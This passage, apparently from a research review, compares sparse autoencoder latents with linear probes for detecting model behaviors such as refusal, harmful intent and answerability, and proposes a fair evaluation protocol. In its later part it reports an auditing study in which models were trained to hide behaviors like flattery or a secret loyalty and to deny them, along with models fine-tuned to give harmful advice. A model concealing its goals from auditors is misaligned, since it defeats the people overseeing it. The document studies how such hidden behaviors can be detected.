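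In Anthropic's bioweapons classification experiments, latents did slightly better than raw activations, perhaps partly because the baseline was weak. Bricken and colleagues took the maximum over the prompt of each latent and of each entry in the raw activation. Single entries rarely mean anything on their own, so their maxima are poor inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline, a probe that learns how much weight to give each token (attention pooling), and compared the methods on a random sample of their tasks.

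| Latents | Raw activations | Tasks on which latents won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over the prompt | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention pooling, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The pattern also appears outside language models. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on a physics model's activations predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for that task. On a set of photographs, Zhang and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original representation, 0.897 for the best combination of TopK latents and 0.752 for the best combination of ReLU latents. They caution that the methods did not receive the same amount of supervision.

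### Chat data and harmful intent

The dictionaries for the 113 tasks were general, so better training data might have closed the gap. Smith and colleagues tested this in their experiments on harmful intent. They suspected that their *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for the chat model did poorly because the training text contained no replies from the model, so they trained new dictionaries on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches helped by about the same amount. Fine-tuning closed about half of the gap between latents and an ordinary probe, which had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

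They also tried to make more room for chat concepts by resetting a random share of the latents before fine-tuning. In another variation, they added the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data, with varying numbers of repeats. Neither change made a difference larger than the noise between training runs.

This is the most direct evidence that oversampling a behavior may not help detect it, but there were only about 4,000 training prompts, and repeating them added no variety. The team also suspected that its tests were too noisy to show small gains, which a larger set of test prompts might reveal.

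Fine-tuning did less to reduce the loss from reconstruction. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe on the original dictionary's reconstruction had an AUC 0.048 lower than a probe on the activations. After fine-tuning, the difference was 0.039, about a fifth smaller. On familiar prompts, it was below 0.003 with either dictionary, so testing only on familiar prompts would have shown almost no loss.

The team recommends fine-tuning a general dictionary on a small amount of chat data as the default for chat models. But it lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing this result and other groups' failures to beat simple methods at steering models and removing knowledge from them. It still expects dictionaries to be useful for investigating puzzling behavior.

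### Choosing latents in one domain and using them in another

Someone who picks a refusal latent by testing it on drug requests needs to know whether it will also activate when the model refuses to write malware. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied this kind of generalization using answerability, a model's ability to recognize whether it can answer a question. They took 2,000 questions about short passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and half of the questions could not be answered from the passage. For the chat version of Gemma 2, they searched a *Gemma Scope* dictionary of 131,000 latents for single latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions at the last token.

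They tested these latents on four other collections:

- IDK, which has questions in the style of SQuAD.
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- Equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value.
- Questions about the age of an actor, who is either famous or invented.

On SQuAD, the best latents at layer 31 were right about 80% of the time and linear probes about 90%. Several latents and the probe also did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on the actors, where the probe did badly. The latents chosen on SQuAD did badly on BoolQ. Combining up to five latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

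The dictionary nevertheless had a latent for each collection that was right more than 80% of the time. Heindrich and colleagues found these latents by searching with examples from the collection itself, and they were often different from the ones chosen on SQuAD. Choosing latents with labeled examples from several domains might solve this problem, but adding text to the dictionary's training mix would not, because the good latents already exist.

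Linear probes had a similar weakness. When the researchers trained probes on ten different samples from SQuAD, the probes had similar directions, but their accuracy on the other collections varied widely. Labeled examples from several domains would probably help probes too, so the study does not clearly favor either method. Its main results also use each latent's value before the threshold, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The study therefore compares a probe fitted to the labels with the best of 131,000 ready-made probes.

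### When the labels cannot separate two concepts

Latents may have an advantage when the labeled examples cannot distinguish the behavior from something that accompanies it. In plainly harmful prompts, for example, harm and refusal usually occur together, so a probe trained on these prompts may learn to detect either one. Yeo and colleagues searched for refusal latents based on their effect on the reply, which gave information that the labels alone did not. The latents they found helped predict refusals of disguised requests.

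Marks considers this kind of problem more important than finding unexpected behaviors, which he thinks accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability research. His example is using SHIFT to remove gender from the biography classifier without labeled data that isolates gender. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, because researchers could usually create the missing examples with enough effort.

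Kantamneni and colleagues tried to remove irrelevant latents by having one language model describe the eight best latents for a task and another rank them by relevance, then keeping only the most relevant. On text that differed from the training examples, this raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. Both gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the change in text, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of that loss.

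### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues argue that comparisons with probes test dictionaries on the wrong task. Researchers name a concept in advance for detection and steering, but in discovery they are looking for the concept, as when they ask what makes readers click on a headline. A probe can show that activations predict clicks, but it does not list the concepts responsible.

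Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues, who trained dictionaries on representations of news headlines and of speeches in the US Congress. They selected the latents that best predicted clicks or the speaker's party and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without a dictionary, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. The dictionaries included concepts such as headlines about protest and speeches that criticize Congress for inaction. Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection, because once a researcher has a description such as "headlines about protest", a person or a language model can label the headlines directly, without the latent.

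These dictionaries show that specialized data can help researchers discover concepts they didn't choose in advance, since Movva and colleagues chose only the subject of the text. Data chosen for a suspected behavior works similarly. If harmful requests make up 10% of the training mix, all the patterns in them become more common, including ones the researcher never suspected. But this doesn't help the dictionary capture behaviors outside that text, such as flattery in ordinary conversations.

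*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar case with images. Dictionaries trained without anatomical labels had latents for the heads, fins and eyes of fish, although the researchers used labels to find the matching latents. The researchers suggest that rare structures may require more data or targeted sampling.

Most of the unexpected findings from work on harmful prompts are about the data. When Smith and colleagues looked for latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best responded to question marks, because the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless set contained questions. Latents also revealed the academic formatting cue in Anthropic's synthetic prompts. Fixing both problems improved the data for every method, including the probes, so comparisons made after the cleanup understate what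 the latents contributed.

However, neither kind of finding requires a specialized dictionary. Smith and colleagues point out that a dictionary for one model can expose flaws in data intended for another. Simple probes can do much the same. In a collection of human and ChatGPT writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected ChatGPT's text by its punctuation, because ChatGPT's text more often ended in a period. When they ran their logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, it was also most active on punctuation.

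Two studies from 2026 tested how well general dictionaries find unknown behaviors in models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used two methods to compare two models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts. The first, adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), passes the responses through a separate model with a dictionary and looks for latents that are active more often on one model's responses. The second has language models describe the differences and group them.

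Both methods detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Only the method without a dictionary detected that the model's average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Neither detected that another model had learned to assume its users were women, an assumption that rarely showed in its responses. A dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model's own activations might have done better, but the study did not include one.

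In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did use the model's own activations. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An investigating model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then had ten guesses at the behavior. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% when another model also wrote varied passages for the trained model to continue. Adding a public dictionary's latents brought little benefit. The latents came from only 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the more specific behaviors. Neither study tested a dictionary trained on text related to the hidden behavior, so the value of specialized dictionaries in this kind of search remains mostly untested.

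### A fair comparison

Comparing detectors for a rare behavior requires several sets of text. If a text is in one set, neither it nor a near copy should appear in another.

| Set | Purpose | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary examples | Raise the behavior's share of the training mix | Specialized dictionary |
| Training examples | Choose latents, fit probes, compute averages | All detectors |
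| Validation examples | Choose settings and thresholds | All detectors |
| Test examples from other sources | Give the final scores | All detectors |
| Unrelated tasks and ordinary text | Measure lost general coverage | Original and specialized dictionaries |

Keeping the dictionary's training examples out of the other sets prevents the dictionary from being tested on text it has memorized, but it can put the probe at a disadvantage. If a researcher has 2,000 labeled examples besides those reserved for validation and testing, and 1,500 go into the dictionary's training mix, only 500 are left to train the detectors. The researcher should also train a probe on all 2,000, since all of them would have been available for the probe without a dictionary.

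The comparison should include at least a linear probe, the difference of averages, and the best latent and best 20 latents from both the original and the specialized dictionary. A control dictionary with the same amount of extra training on ordinary text shows whether the specialized text caused any improvement. It is also worth including a language model that reads the text and judges it directly. Peng and colleagues describe a test on 500 concepts in which both direct judgment by a language model and logistic regression beat latents.

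Another useful control is a dictionary with partly random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the best single latents from these dictionaries detected concepts such as professions and programming languages about as accurately as the best ones from fully trained dictionaries. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a concept by chance. A good score from one latent is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary learned the behavior from the specialized training data.

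Results should come from several dictionary seeds and several samples of the labeled examples. Delisle and Tan used five seeds and removed test texts that also appeared in the training data. They also chose the latents anew in each round of cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training examples. Choosing them once on all the examples would leak information from the held-out part. A larger test set also makes the measured accuracy more precise. For a detector that is right 90% of the time, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 test examples and 0.7 points with 1,945, the average in the 113-task study.

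AUC alone can make a detector of rare behaviors look better than it is. If every conversation with the behavior scores higher than exactly 99.9% of ordinary conversations, the AUC is 0.999. But if the behavior occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a threshold that catches every case also flags about ten ordinary conversations for each real one. Researchers should therefore also measure how many real cases each method catches at a false-alarm rate low enough for the intended use.

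The 113 tasks can also show what a dictionary lost through specialization. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares dictionary methods on them, using only the best one or five latents for each task. Running the same test before and after specialization would show whether the dictionary still has usable latents for ordinary concepts. Variance explained on ordinary text cannot show this.

Discovering unexpected patterns needs a separate test because no labels exist in advance. One option is to have someone list the patterns suggested by the specialized dictionary, the original dictionary and a language model that reads the same text, then check each on new text. Kempf and colleagues did this for differences between models, using 500 new prompts. They measured how often a proposed difference appeared in a pair of responses and, when it did, how often it identified the right model. Harmful financial advice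 appeared in 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4%) and identified the right model every time. A ranking that combined the two measures could have placed it below a common but unreliable difference, so the measures should be reported separately for rare behaviors.
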